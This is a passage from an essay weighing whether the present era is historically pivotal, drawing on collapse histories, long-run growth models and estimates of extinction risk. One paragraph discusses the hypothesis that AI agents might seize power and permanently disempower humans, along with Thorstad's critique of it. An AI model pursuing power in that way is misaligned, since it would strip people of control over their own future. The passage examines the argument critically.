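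Diamond then compares the island with the Earth. Like the islanders, we have nowhere to flee and nobody to ask for help. When the cities of Sumer or the Maya declined, people could move away, and societies elsewhere carried on. If today's global society collapsed, there would be no society outside it from which people could rebuild. Diamond doesn't expect new technology to solve the problem, because inventions often cause new problems. Engineers welcomed CFCs as safe refrigerants decades before chemists worked out that they destroy the ozone layer.

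Wright and Diamond both say the matter will be settled soon. Wright ends his book by claiming that this is humanity's last chance to get the future right. Diamond thought the world's environmental problems would be resolved within the lifetimes of people who were young in 2005, either by choice or through famine, disease and war. His claim is more specific than Parfit's "next few centuries", and we could find out within this century whether he was right.

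Archaeologists have since rejected much of Diamond's account of Rapa Nui. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argued in the 2000s that Polynesians arrived only around 1200, that the rats they brought ate the palm nuts and stopped the forest from growing back, and that the population was never much above 3,000. They placed the disaster after 1722 and blamed European diseases and then the Peruvian slave raids of the 1860s. Diamond replied in 2011 that forests had survived rats on many other Pacific islands, and that palm stumps on Rapa Nui showed signs of cutting and burning. His reply concerns what killed the trees and doesn't show that the population crashed.

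In a 2024 study, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to measure Easter Island's rock gardens, fields that the islanders covered with stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. They found less than one square kilometre of them, far below earlier estimates. They concluded that the island could have fed only about 3,000 people, so the much larger population that Diamond thought had crashed probably never existed.

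In the other study, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced ancient DNA from 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe population crash can be detected generations later because the survivors' descendants come from few ancestors and share long stretches of identical DNA. The team found no sign of a crash in the 1600s, and the population seems to have grown steadily until the 1860s. The genomes also contained about 10 per cent Native American ancestry, from contact that the team dated to between 1250 and 1430. The islanders, or people they met, had evidently crossed the ocean between Polynesia and the Americas, so the island was less isolated than Diamond's comparison with the Earth requires.

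The journalist Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, says Diamond's theory of the island's collapse has been debunked. This is fair for the part about an early population crash, though nobody disputes that the forest disappeared. Some of Wright's cases are also disputed. In 1985 the Assyriologist Marvin Powell argued that historians had misread the Sumerian tablets behind the salt theory, and that Sumerian farmers knew how to wash salt out of their fields.

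Diamond and Wright are still right that a global society has nowhere outside itself to turn, because that point depends only on geography. But that shows only how bad a collapse would be. To show that one is likely, they need evidence that societies tend to overshoot, and for this they rely on past cases. Even on Diamond's own evidence, Rapa Nui was unusual. He and Barry Rolett compared 69 Pacific islands in 2004 and found that Rapa Nui was dry, cool, small and remote, which is nearly the worst possible combination for keeping a forest. *Collapse* also has chapters on societies that managed their resources well, such as Tokugawa Japan, which regrew its forests. Without the crash on Rapa Nui, the record looks much more mixed. Direct measurements of carbon dioxide give a better argument for worrying about it than the island does.

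### Suleyman: inventions that nobody can contain

Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, thinks the danger comes from the way inventions spread. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he presents history as a series of waves, each driven by a few general-purpose technologies such as farming, writing, steam power or electricity. People copy a useful invention, more producers make it cheaper, and others combine it with existing tools to make something new. Rulers and craftsmen have often tried to stop this, as when the Ottomans restricted printing and English weavers smashed machines, but he thinks such efforts nearly always failed in the end. His main exception is nuclear weapons, which only nine states have, partly because they are so expensive and difficult to build, and even these have led to several close calls.

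In his view the coming wave, mainly AI and synthetic biology, will be much harder to contain. Both are getting cheaper and improving very quickly, and both have military as well as civilian uses. AI can also act with some independence. A small group might soon be able to do damage that once took an army. Governments fear falling behind their rivals, companies want profits, and scientists want to publish and be first.

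He thinks this leaves a dilemma. If the technologies spread freely, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe. If governments try to prevent this by watching every laboratory and every computer, they may create a dystopia. He also doesn't think we can give up on new technology, because modern societies need it to cope with ageing populations and a warming climate. He therefore looks for a narrow path between the two, with measures ranging from technical safety research to international treaties. He admits that containing these technologies looks impossible given the historical record, but insists that it must be possible.

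The historical record may be less discouraging than he thinks, because a list of famous technologies is mostly a list of those that spread. We hear much less about the ones people abandoned or never built. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), pointing to valuable technologies that people have held back for ethical or safety reasons, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. Governments also phased out most CFCs after 1987. Suleyman acknowledges such cases but replies that they were narrow. CFCs, for instance, had substitutes, and nobody expected them to provide a military advantage. His reply has some force, but it implies that containment depends on the technology and its rivals. If so, we can't use a general rule from history to settle what will happen with AI.

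Some of the examples of failed containment are questionable as well. Many books say that Ottoman sultans banned printing in 1485 and 1515, but the historian Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), found very little evidence that they did. She traced the story largely to European writers who repeated one another. If there was no ban, the Ottomans may have had less use for presses, and the case shows nothing about containment. If there was a ban, it seems to have worked rather well, since the first Ottoman Turkish press didn't open until the 1720s, more than two centuries later. For anyone who believes that the next hundred years are decisive, delaying a dangerous technology for that long would be a success.

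Suleyman's argument depends on his history more than Harari's does, because his claim that technology is "rarely contained" generalises from past cases, and a biased choice of cases would undermine it. His claim about falling costs doesn't have this problem, since anyone can check what it costs to synthesise DNA or run an AI model. Suleyman also builds the technology he describes, and people who believe that nobody can stop it have less reason to ask him to stop.

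### Kemp: a few people at the top

Kemp doubts that technology spreads by itself. He is an Australian researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and has criticised how others in his field study such risks. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he avoids the word "civilisation" and calls states and empires "Goliaths", meaning hierarchies in which one person or group rules through the ability to inflict violence.

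As Wismayer describes the argument, people lived for most of our species' 300,000 years in groups that kept would-be bullies in check by teasing, shaming or expelling them. Goliaths arose where would-be rulers found three things that Kemp calls "Goliath fuels". The first is lootable resources, above all grain, which tax collectors can see, store and steal. The second is weapons that a few people can monopolise, such as bronze swords, because the metal was scarce. The third is "caged land", which people can't easily leave. The Nile Valley and Han China, with its wall, had all or most of these fuels.

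Kemp thinks such states create the conditions for their own collapse. Competition for status rewards unusually ruthless people, who take more and more from everyone else. Inequality grows, elites fight one another and ordinary people lose any reason to defend the state. Then a drought or invasion that a healthier society would have survived brings the state down. His example is Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For around a thousand years its houses were much the same size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then the houses became more unequal, and by one estimate the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in three centuries. People abandoned the town a few centuries later.

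Ordinary people often did better after states collapsed. Kemp cites skeletons showing that by the end of the Western Roman Empire, people under its rule were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued. Average height rose again after the empire fell. He also says that in the ten years after the Somali government collapsed in 1991, extreme poverty fell by 20 per cent and maternal mortality by 30 per cent. The Somali example needs more care than he gives it in conversation, because those ten years began with a famine that killed more than 200,000 people.

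The stories draw on a dataset that Kemp named the Mortality of States index, or MOROS, after the Greek god of doom. Wismayer says it covers 300 states over five millennia, while Penguin's *Goliath’s Curse* (2025) advertises more than 440 "societal lifespans". The peer-reviewed version has 324 states, all from before 1800. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, which Kemp co-wrote, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis to these states. Medical researchers use this method to study how the risk of death changes with age. The paper found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years or so and then levelled off, and a few states lasted for millennia. It found a similar pattern in Seshat, a separate database of past societies. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who co-wrote the paper, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to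 collapse* that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and whether they cause a collapse depends on what is happening inside the society.

Kemp concludes that the next collapse will be much worse than earlier ones. The whole world now forms one "Global Goliath". Its lootable resources include data and fossil fuels, its rulers have nuclear weapons, and borders and surveillance make its land more caged than ever. When Rome fell, people could go back to farming for themselves, but eight billion people can't go back to hunting and gathering, which Kemp says would require several Earths. He calls this a "rungless ladder", because the higher people climb, the further they have to fall. He thinks the most likely outcome is "self-termination", a collapse that global society brings on itself.

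Kemp blames particular groups rather than humanity as a whole. The publisher's summary on the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Goliath's Curse* page names the fossil fuel industry, big technology companies and military-industrial complexes as the ones producing new ways of killing everybody. A handful of governments own the nuclear weapons and a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and Kemp notes that AI leaders talk about how it might wipe out humanity while lobbying against regulation. He would take decisions about such technologies away from them. He imagines a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans deciding in 1945 whether to test the first atomic bomb, and is almost certain that they would have said no. It is hard to be so sure, because a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of having dropped the bomb on Japanese cities, though they were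 judging a weapon that had already worked and a war that was ending.

Reviews of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* have mostly been good. *Publishers Weekly* calls the book brilliant and unnerving, and Ed Simon in *The New York Times* compared it to the economist Thomas Piketty "filtered through Mad Max". A 2026 review in *Resilience* praises the history but says that Kemp fails to show the way forward. He does propose citizens' juries, charges for environmental damage and a $10 million limit on personal wealth, but he has more trouble explaining how the rulers he describes would agree to them.

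Part of Kemp's account of prehistory is disputed. Graeber and Wengrow call the idea of early equality a "damaging myth", although Times Higher Education's *The Dawn of Everything, by David Graeber and David Wengrow* objects that they describe foragers ridiculing and shunning bullies, much as Kemp does. Kemp relies on a 2013 survey of almost 3,000 Palaeolithic skeletons from more than 400 sites, which found one clear case of mass killing. Steven Pinker had estimated that 15 per cent of Palaeolithic people died violently. The survey covers much more evidence than a few chosen cases would, but many violent deaths leave no mark on bone, so the true rate of violent death must be higher than the skeletons show.

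The link between inequality and collapse is less secure than it looks. Kemp says that signs of inequality increased before almost every collapse, but he also describes every state as a dominance hierarchy in which inequality tended to grow. If it also grew in states that lasted another 300 years, its growth before a collapse has a Bayes factor close to one and is almost no evidence of a link. We would need to know how often inequality rose and no collapse followed. We can't get this from the survival analysis, which measures how long states lasted but not how unequal they were.

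A state can also end without its society collapsing. *The vulnerability of aging states* counts conquests and coups among the causes of states' ends, and village life may have changed very little after either. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of Old World history, only 30 per cent of states broke down from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. A single global society has no neighbours, so if the simulation is roughly right, the most common way for a state to end no longer exists. But all of the largest simulated empires broke down from within, which is closer to what Kemp expects. Internal breakdown is one of the simulation's assumptions, so the simulation can't confirm that real empires fell for that reason. There has also only ever been one global society, so there are no others to compare it with. Marten Scheffer, lead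 author on *The vulnerability of aging states*, told the University of Exeter that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones. This caution is sensible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that self-termination is the most likely outcome.

Even if Kemp is wrong about Çatalhöyük, he could still have a case about the present, because nuclear weapons exist and very few people control them. But he needs the history to support his diagnosis that rule by a few is what makes technology dangerous, and so to support his remedy. This puts him directly at odds with Suleyman, who fears that dangerous technology will reach too many people and is prepared to consider much stronger state control to prevent it. Kemp would see a state with that much control as another Goliath. If only a handful of companies and governments can build the most dangerous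 systems, it should be possible to regulate them without watching everyone else, but citizens' juries won't be enough if anyone with a laptop can soon do it. Which of them is right depends mainly on how quickly the cost of building such systems falls, and we can't learn that from the history of ancient states.

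## Does the long record of growth set the present apart?

Kemp and Diamond argue from particular societies, so their critics can dispute the cases one at a time. Economists have tried to answer the question with a single series of estimates of world output in each period. The estimates are rough before 1800 and close to guesswork before the first censuses, but nobody disputes that output grew extremely slowly for nearly all of human history and grows quickly now. It is less clear how long the fast growth will last and whether the present decade stands out within it.

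### Why growth at today's rate cannot last

If the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, somewhat below its recent rate, it doubles about every 35 years and after 10,000 years is about 10^86 times as large (1.02^10,000). The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument of this kind in *Limits to growth* (2009). In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, he assumes a doubling every fifteen years, gets a factor of 10^200, and points out that our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Even at 2 per cent a year, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^16 economies the size of today's world economy.

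Nothing travels faster than light, so nobody could reach most of the galaxy in that time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill therefore counts only the atoms within 10,000 light years. There are fewer than 10^67 of them, which raises the figure to about 10^19 world economies per atom.

Economic value could still grow without more atoms, though, because people might pay more and more for better arrangements of the same ones. Hanson considered whether virtual reality could provide unlimited living standards and doubted that anyone would value it so highly. Holden Karnofsky, who repeated the argument on his blog, Cold Takes, admits that he has not proved endless growth mathematically impossible, but he thinks that people who had learned how best to arrange matter would soon get close to the limit, rather than go on improving by 2 per cent a year for thousands of years. A reader of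 his post *This Can't Go On* (2021) objects that an intuition about how much value an atom can hold is not a law of physics, and names the economist Bryan Caplan as someone who doesn't share it. The reader is right, but even if the real limit were a trillion times higher than Hanson supposed, growth at 2 per cent a year would reach it only 1,400 years later.

So growth at today's rate must be a brief episode in any long human history. It could still last thousands of years, since an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would take about 8,200 years to grow by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

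The same calculation limits past growth much more tightly. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimates that world output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. Growth of 2 per cent a year would produce that increase in about 540 years, so it can't have lasted longer than that. It seems to have begun only around 1870. We therefore live near the start of the fast period if it lasts for millennia, but we may live near its end if it doesn't.

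### Hanson's eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) divides the past into eras in which the economy doubled at a steady pace, with growth in each era more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson took estimates of world output by the economist Brad De Long and replaced the oldest with newer ones, for a total of 54 data points covering two million years. In a draft of May 2000, he tried two ways of joining the eras. One adds their output together. The other, which he preferred, allows old and new kinds of production to support or displace each other, so the change can be gradual or sudden.

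| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson found no good interpretation for the unnamed era, which seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He explains the other changes as the result of a faster-growing way of living that starts as a tiny part of the old economy and keeps growing at its own rate until it dominates. Farmers, for example, had been multiplying for thousands of years before their output exceeded that of foragers, which happened between 4900 and 4700 BC in both models.

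Both models fit the data with an average error of less than 2 per cent. But they have many adjustable parameters and little reliable data to fit, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds.

Hanson also asked when another era might begin. If it sped up growth as much as earlier ones had, the world economy would double in weeks, or in days according to the final version of December 2000. He thought the evidence for this was weak, and it is, since it comes from two or three past changes. When he assumed that the industrial era would increase output as much as one of the earlier eras had, his preferred model put the next change in 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed. The same model predicts that industrial growth will approach a doubling every 6.3 years, or nearly 12 per cent a year. The world economy took 19 years to double after 2000.

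If Hanson is right about the past, growth is unusual only when one era gives way to another. The last such change took place from the eighteenth to the twentieth century. Unless another one is coming, the 2020s are an ordinary decade of the industrial era.

### More people, more ideas

Other economists see growth as a single process that has been speeding up all along. They describe it with the equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), where x is the size of the population or the economy and dx/dt is the amount it gains per year. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the growth rate rises with size and growth is hyperbolic.

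Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. When b = 1, doubling the size of an economy doubles its percentage growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Growth also reaches infinity at a finite date for any other positive b, because the equation implies that x^(−b) falls by a constant amount, ab, every year. When x^(−b) reaches zero, x is infinite.

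Michael Kremer gave an economic reason for this pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field. More people have more ideas, those ideas help produce more food, and more food supports more people. Kremer assumed that until recently any extra food led to more people rather than richer ones, as Thomas Malthus had argued. This let him use population as a measure of technology, and he fitted the equation to population estimates going back a million years.

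He also had a test that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas cut several populations off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger landmasses should have ended up with better technology. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This is good evidence that a larger population helps technology advance, but five cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Diamond, for instance, has argued that Eurasia had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

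The most careful version of the hyperbolic reading is David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman uses world output instead of population and adds random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can affect everything that follows. From data since 10,000 BC, he estimates b at 0.55, which means each doubling should take about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from 2019, his model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

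Roodman thinks the infinity shows that economies of this kind are unstable, and might collapse as easily as explode. He doesn't expect infinite output, which physics forbids. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output shoots up and then falls to zero.

He also questions the common assumption that steady growth is normal and needs no explanation. In standard theory, growth stays steady only if economists assume that something else, such as population or technology, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. If population, capital and technology all depend on output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 per cent in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Nobody has a simple explanation for this, which is a reason not to assume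 that the steady growth of the last two centuries will continue, but it doesn't show which way growth will change.

His simulations also suggest that chance has a large effect on when growth takes off. When he ran the model many times from 10,000 BC, growth took off by 3000 BC in one run but still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. If that is roughly right, the twenty-first century may not have been the natural time for a takeoff.

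### Friday 13 November 2026

People have had more than sixty years to test one hyperbolic forecast. In 1960 the journal *Science* published an article by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who had fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their formula was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Since 0.99 is so close to 1, the population doubles roughly whenever the time left halves. It becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the exact day as a joke, and 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday.

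The table compares their curve with later United Nations estimates.

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The real population stayed ahead of the curve until about 1995, so thirty years after publication the forecast still looked slightly too low. But world population growth had already peaked, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968. It then fell by half, while the formula required it to rise to 14 per cent by 2020. A curve can match the totals for decades after the growth rate stops following it, because slower growth takes a long time to have much effect on the total.

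The trend broke because people had fewer children. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. The economist Oded Galor explains this by the growing value of education: as technology advanced, parents had more reason to raise a few well-schooled children than many unschooled ones. Better contraception and lower child mortality also contributed. Extra output stopped producing extra people, which broke one link in Kremer's loop. If machines could produce ideas in people's place, they might restore the loop, but we can't tell from the historical record whether they will.

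Economic growth didn't slow as much as population growth, since people became richer instead of more numerous. This is partly why Roodman used output. When he fitted his model to population alone, the median date at which it reaches infinity moved from 2047 to 2175.

### Singularities in the history of everything

Some writers have looked for the same curve in the whole history of life. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed about twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the information revolution of the 1990s, and found that each phase was a little over a third as long as the one before. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, combined milestones from existing lists, including Sagan's Cosmic Calendar. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to both sets of events. The curves reached infinity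 in 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for Modis's, very close to von Foerster's date.

Neither Korotayev nor Modis thinks change will become infinitely fast. Korotayev expects it to slow after the 2020s. Modis fits an S-shaped curve, on which milestones become rarer again once growth passes its midpoint.

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors chose the events in both lists, the same weakness that Spier saw in Christian's thresholds. Most people can name several important inventions of the last century and few from the tenth millennium BC, so a list of important events gets denser towards the time of writing. Suppose someone picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps shrink by the same factor each time and approach zero at the time of writing only because of how that person spaced the events, so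 someone who made a list in the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to single choices. Roodman describes an early example by François Meyer, who in 1947 marked upswings in human development at 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Each gap is about 40 per cent of the one before, and if the gaps keep shrinking at that rate, they reach zero around 2190. If we date the last upswing a century later, to 1850, when far more of Europe had industry, they reach zero around 2430, more than two centuries later.

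Output and population figures are better evidence than this, because the years in which people lived don't depend on economists' choices. But economists still have to estimate how many people there were.

### Garfinkel's objections and Roodman's replies

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used before, such as counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, and found no clear sign of hyperbolic growth. When he fitted the equation to the standard population series up to 1700, his range for b was about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the preindustrial data are consistent with exponential growth.

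Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he claims that a single change from one kind of economy to another explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. Farming societies got their energy from plants and muscle, few of their members could read, and almost nobody did organised research. He thinks all this changed within a few centuries, and he finds it odd to treat so many differences as noise around one smooth curve.

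In a long exchange below the post, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that the economy grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated before industrialization. But he accepted that this argument depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the preceding 10,000 years, which is not wildly different from the fortyfold or so in the standard estimates. An error of the size Garfinkel thinks likely would remove most of the evidence for early acceleration.

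Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, as Kremer found, although any positive b leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also complained that both sides called fits good or bad without saying how large the random errors should be, and any curve fits if the errors can be as large as you like. In his paper he had already checked what would happen if the ancient figures were all too high or all too low, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. This is reassuring about errors in one direction, but much less so about errors that differ between periods, the kind that could create or hide a trend.

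The same paper contains some of the best evidence against a smooth curve. When Roodman fitted his model only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was near the top of the model's predicted range. The same was true for 1870 and 1913, while the figures since 1990 were low in the range. Three such high results in a row would be very unlikely if growth had followed his equation with random shocks. Roodman grants that growth may have sped up in bursts, as Hanson thought.

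Roodman and Garfinkel ended up disagreeing less than the title of Garfinkel's post suggests. Roodman notes that a history of bursts allows for another one, and Garfinkel agrees that two past jumps make a third fairly likely. Karnofsky takes a similar position in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, where he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. The record therefore gives some reason not to assume that growth will stay as it is, but hardly any information about when it will change.

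### Slower growth and fewer people

World economic growth has slowed over the last half-century. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, plots how long the world economy took to double at different times. Until about 1960, the points lie close to a straight line that would have brought the doubling time to zero early in the twenty-first century.

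Roodman's results show how quickly such forecasts can go out of date. With data ending in 2000, his model's median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved that date to 2047, because the economy had grown more slowly than the model predicted.

Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied productivity, meaning output that extra labour and capital can't account for, and found that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but only 1 per cent by the time it reaches 200. Looking further back, he found that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930 and stayed fairly constant in between. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report the same pattern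 across countries and periods, and find that it also matches professional forecasts. If they are right, growth rates fall unless something raises the yearly gain again. That pattern would fit Hanson's bursts better than a hyperbola.

New ideas may also be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Roodman replies that growth can still accelerate if the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for this. That was easier when the population was growing by 2 per cent a year. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and it counted 63 countries and territories whose populations had already peaked, including China and Japan. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has shown that in models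 like Kremer's, if the population keeps shrinking, the stock of ideas levels off and living standards stagnate.

Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that most long-range projections by economists show growth continuing to decline. These projections could all be wrong, and few people in 1700 would have predicted the growth of the next two centuries. But if we judge only by the record, slower growth is at least as natural a forecast for the coming decades as an explosion.

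It is hard to single out the present decade from the record of growth. The world economy grew by roughly 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and 3 per cent in the 2010s, and population growth also peaked in the 1960s, so if the fastest growth marked the most pivotal decade, it would be the 1960s. The economy now adds far more in absolute terms each year than it did then, but it will probably add even more in the 2050s. The record does single out a period of a few centuries, starting around the Industrial Revolution and ending at some unknown date, in which output grows many times faster than it did before and faster than it can in the very long run. MacAskill argues that living in a period of unusually fast growth would plausibly make any time in the next few centuries about as influential as today. On that view, growth is some evidence for Parfit's claim about the next few centuries, but no reason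 to spend money now rather than in 2100.

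## Is the risk of extinction higher now than before or after?

Growth makes a few centuries stand out from the rest of history, and the risk of extinction might make them stand out more. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan imagined a sequence of events that might happen on many planets. Life evolves slowly, intelligence appears, and then "in a flash" intelligent beings invent things that can transform or destroy their world. Some civilisations limit how they use these powers and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others die out. Sagan had no other civilisations to study, so the passage is a guess. There is much better evidence that existential risk has risen than that it will later fall.

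### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord dates the start of Sagan's period to July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, because from then on people posed a greater danger to humanity than nature did. He thinks the period can last a few centuries at most, since people will either learn to control the danger or succumb to it. He also estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

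| Cause | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| All natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord meant these figures to be only roughly the right size. They cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and they assume that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risks. The period begins with the atomic bomb, but nuclear war contributes very little to the total. Most of it comes from AI and engineered diseases, so the one in six is mainly a forecast about technologies that were still immature in 2020. Ord's estimate for the whole twentieth century was about one in a hundred.

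Ord declined to give new risk estimates in *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024) because none of the old ones had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had gone down, since emissions were well below the worst pathway and climate scientists had found extreme warming less likely. He thought nuclear risk had gone up because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that provided about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace had stopped funding it.

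Ord's view of pandemics and AI was mixed. Scientists had developed Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preventing the next pandemic. Language models had learned much about human values from text, but the problem of making them act on those values remained. The largest technology companies had also begun to race one another. Ord was somewhat reassured that language models are not inherently agents, though he expected people to make agents out of them, and companies have since done so.

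Critics have mostly attacked the two largest entries in the table. *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor 2020) reassessed Ord's figures for AI and pandemics. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examined a common argument for high AI risk, which is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI agents with many different goals might seize it from humans. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals too, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other things. The argument leads to catastrophe only if agents want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

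He is right that the argument needs this stronger premise, but his evidence against it is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it said no. That answer is evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do under pressure, which is the problem Ord thought remained.

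### What our survival says about natural risk

The evidence about the past is much firmer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural risk could have been, given how long humanity has survived. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 500 million, so we can safely reject a risk that high.

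The paper sets two limits in this way. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 per year, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving for 200,000 years, so the paper concludes that the true risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million, so it concludes that the true risk is almost certainly lower. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* reduces the first limit to 1 in 870,000 per year. Per century, that limit is about 1 in 870 based on 200,000 years of survival and 1 in 8,700 based on two million.

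The method covers every natural hazard, including any nobody has thought of. But it gives only an upper bound, and the real risk could be far lower.

Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck instead of a low risk of extinction, because if humanity had died out early, nobody would be here to study its history.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If this ability arises by chance and usually takes a million years, while extinction usually comes within a thousand, a few lucky species will still acquire the ability before they die out. They will typically do so within about a thousand years, because hardly any last longer, so their scientists would find a shorter record than ours have found. In this model, the limit of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, however slowly the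 ability tends to arise.

The objection succeeds if science could not have arisen any sooner. If science always takes 200,000 years to arise, every species that does the calculation will find at least 200,000 years of survival, whatever the risk was. The paper calls a fixed delay implausible, and points out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they were common in Europe. This variation is only modest evidence that science could have come much sooner, since farming and writing appeared only after the last ice age.

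Other species provide a better check, because their survival has little to do with whether humans became scientists. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest standard estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is well within the limits. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. By one estimate, supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years, more often than the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. But people in South Africa seem to have thrived through the worst eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, which means that few supervolcanic eruptions can be deadly enough to end our species.

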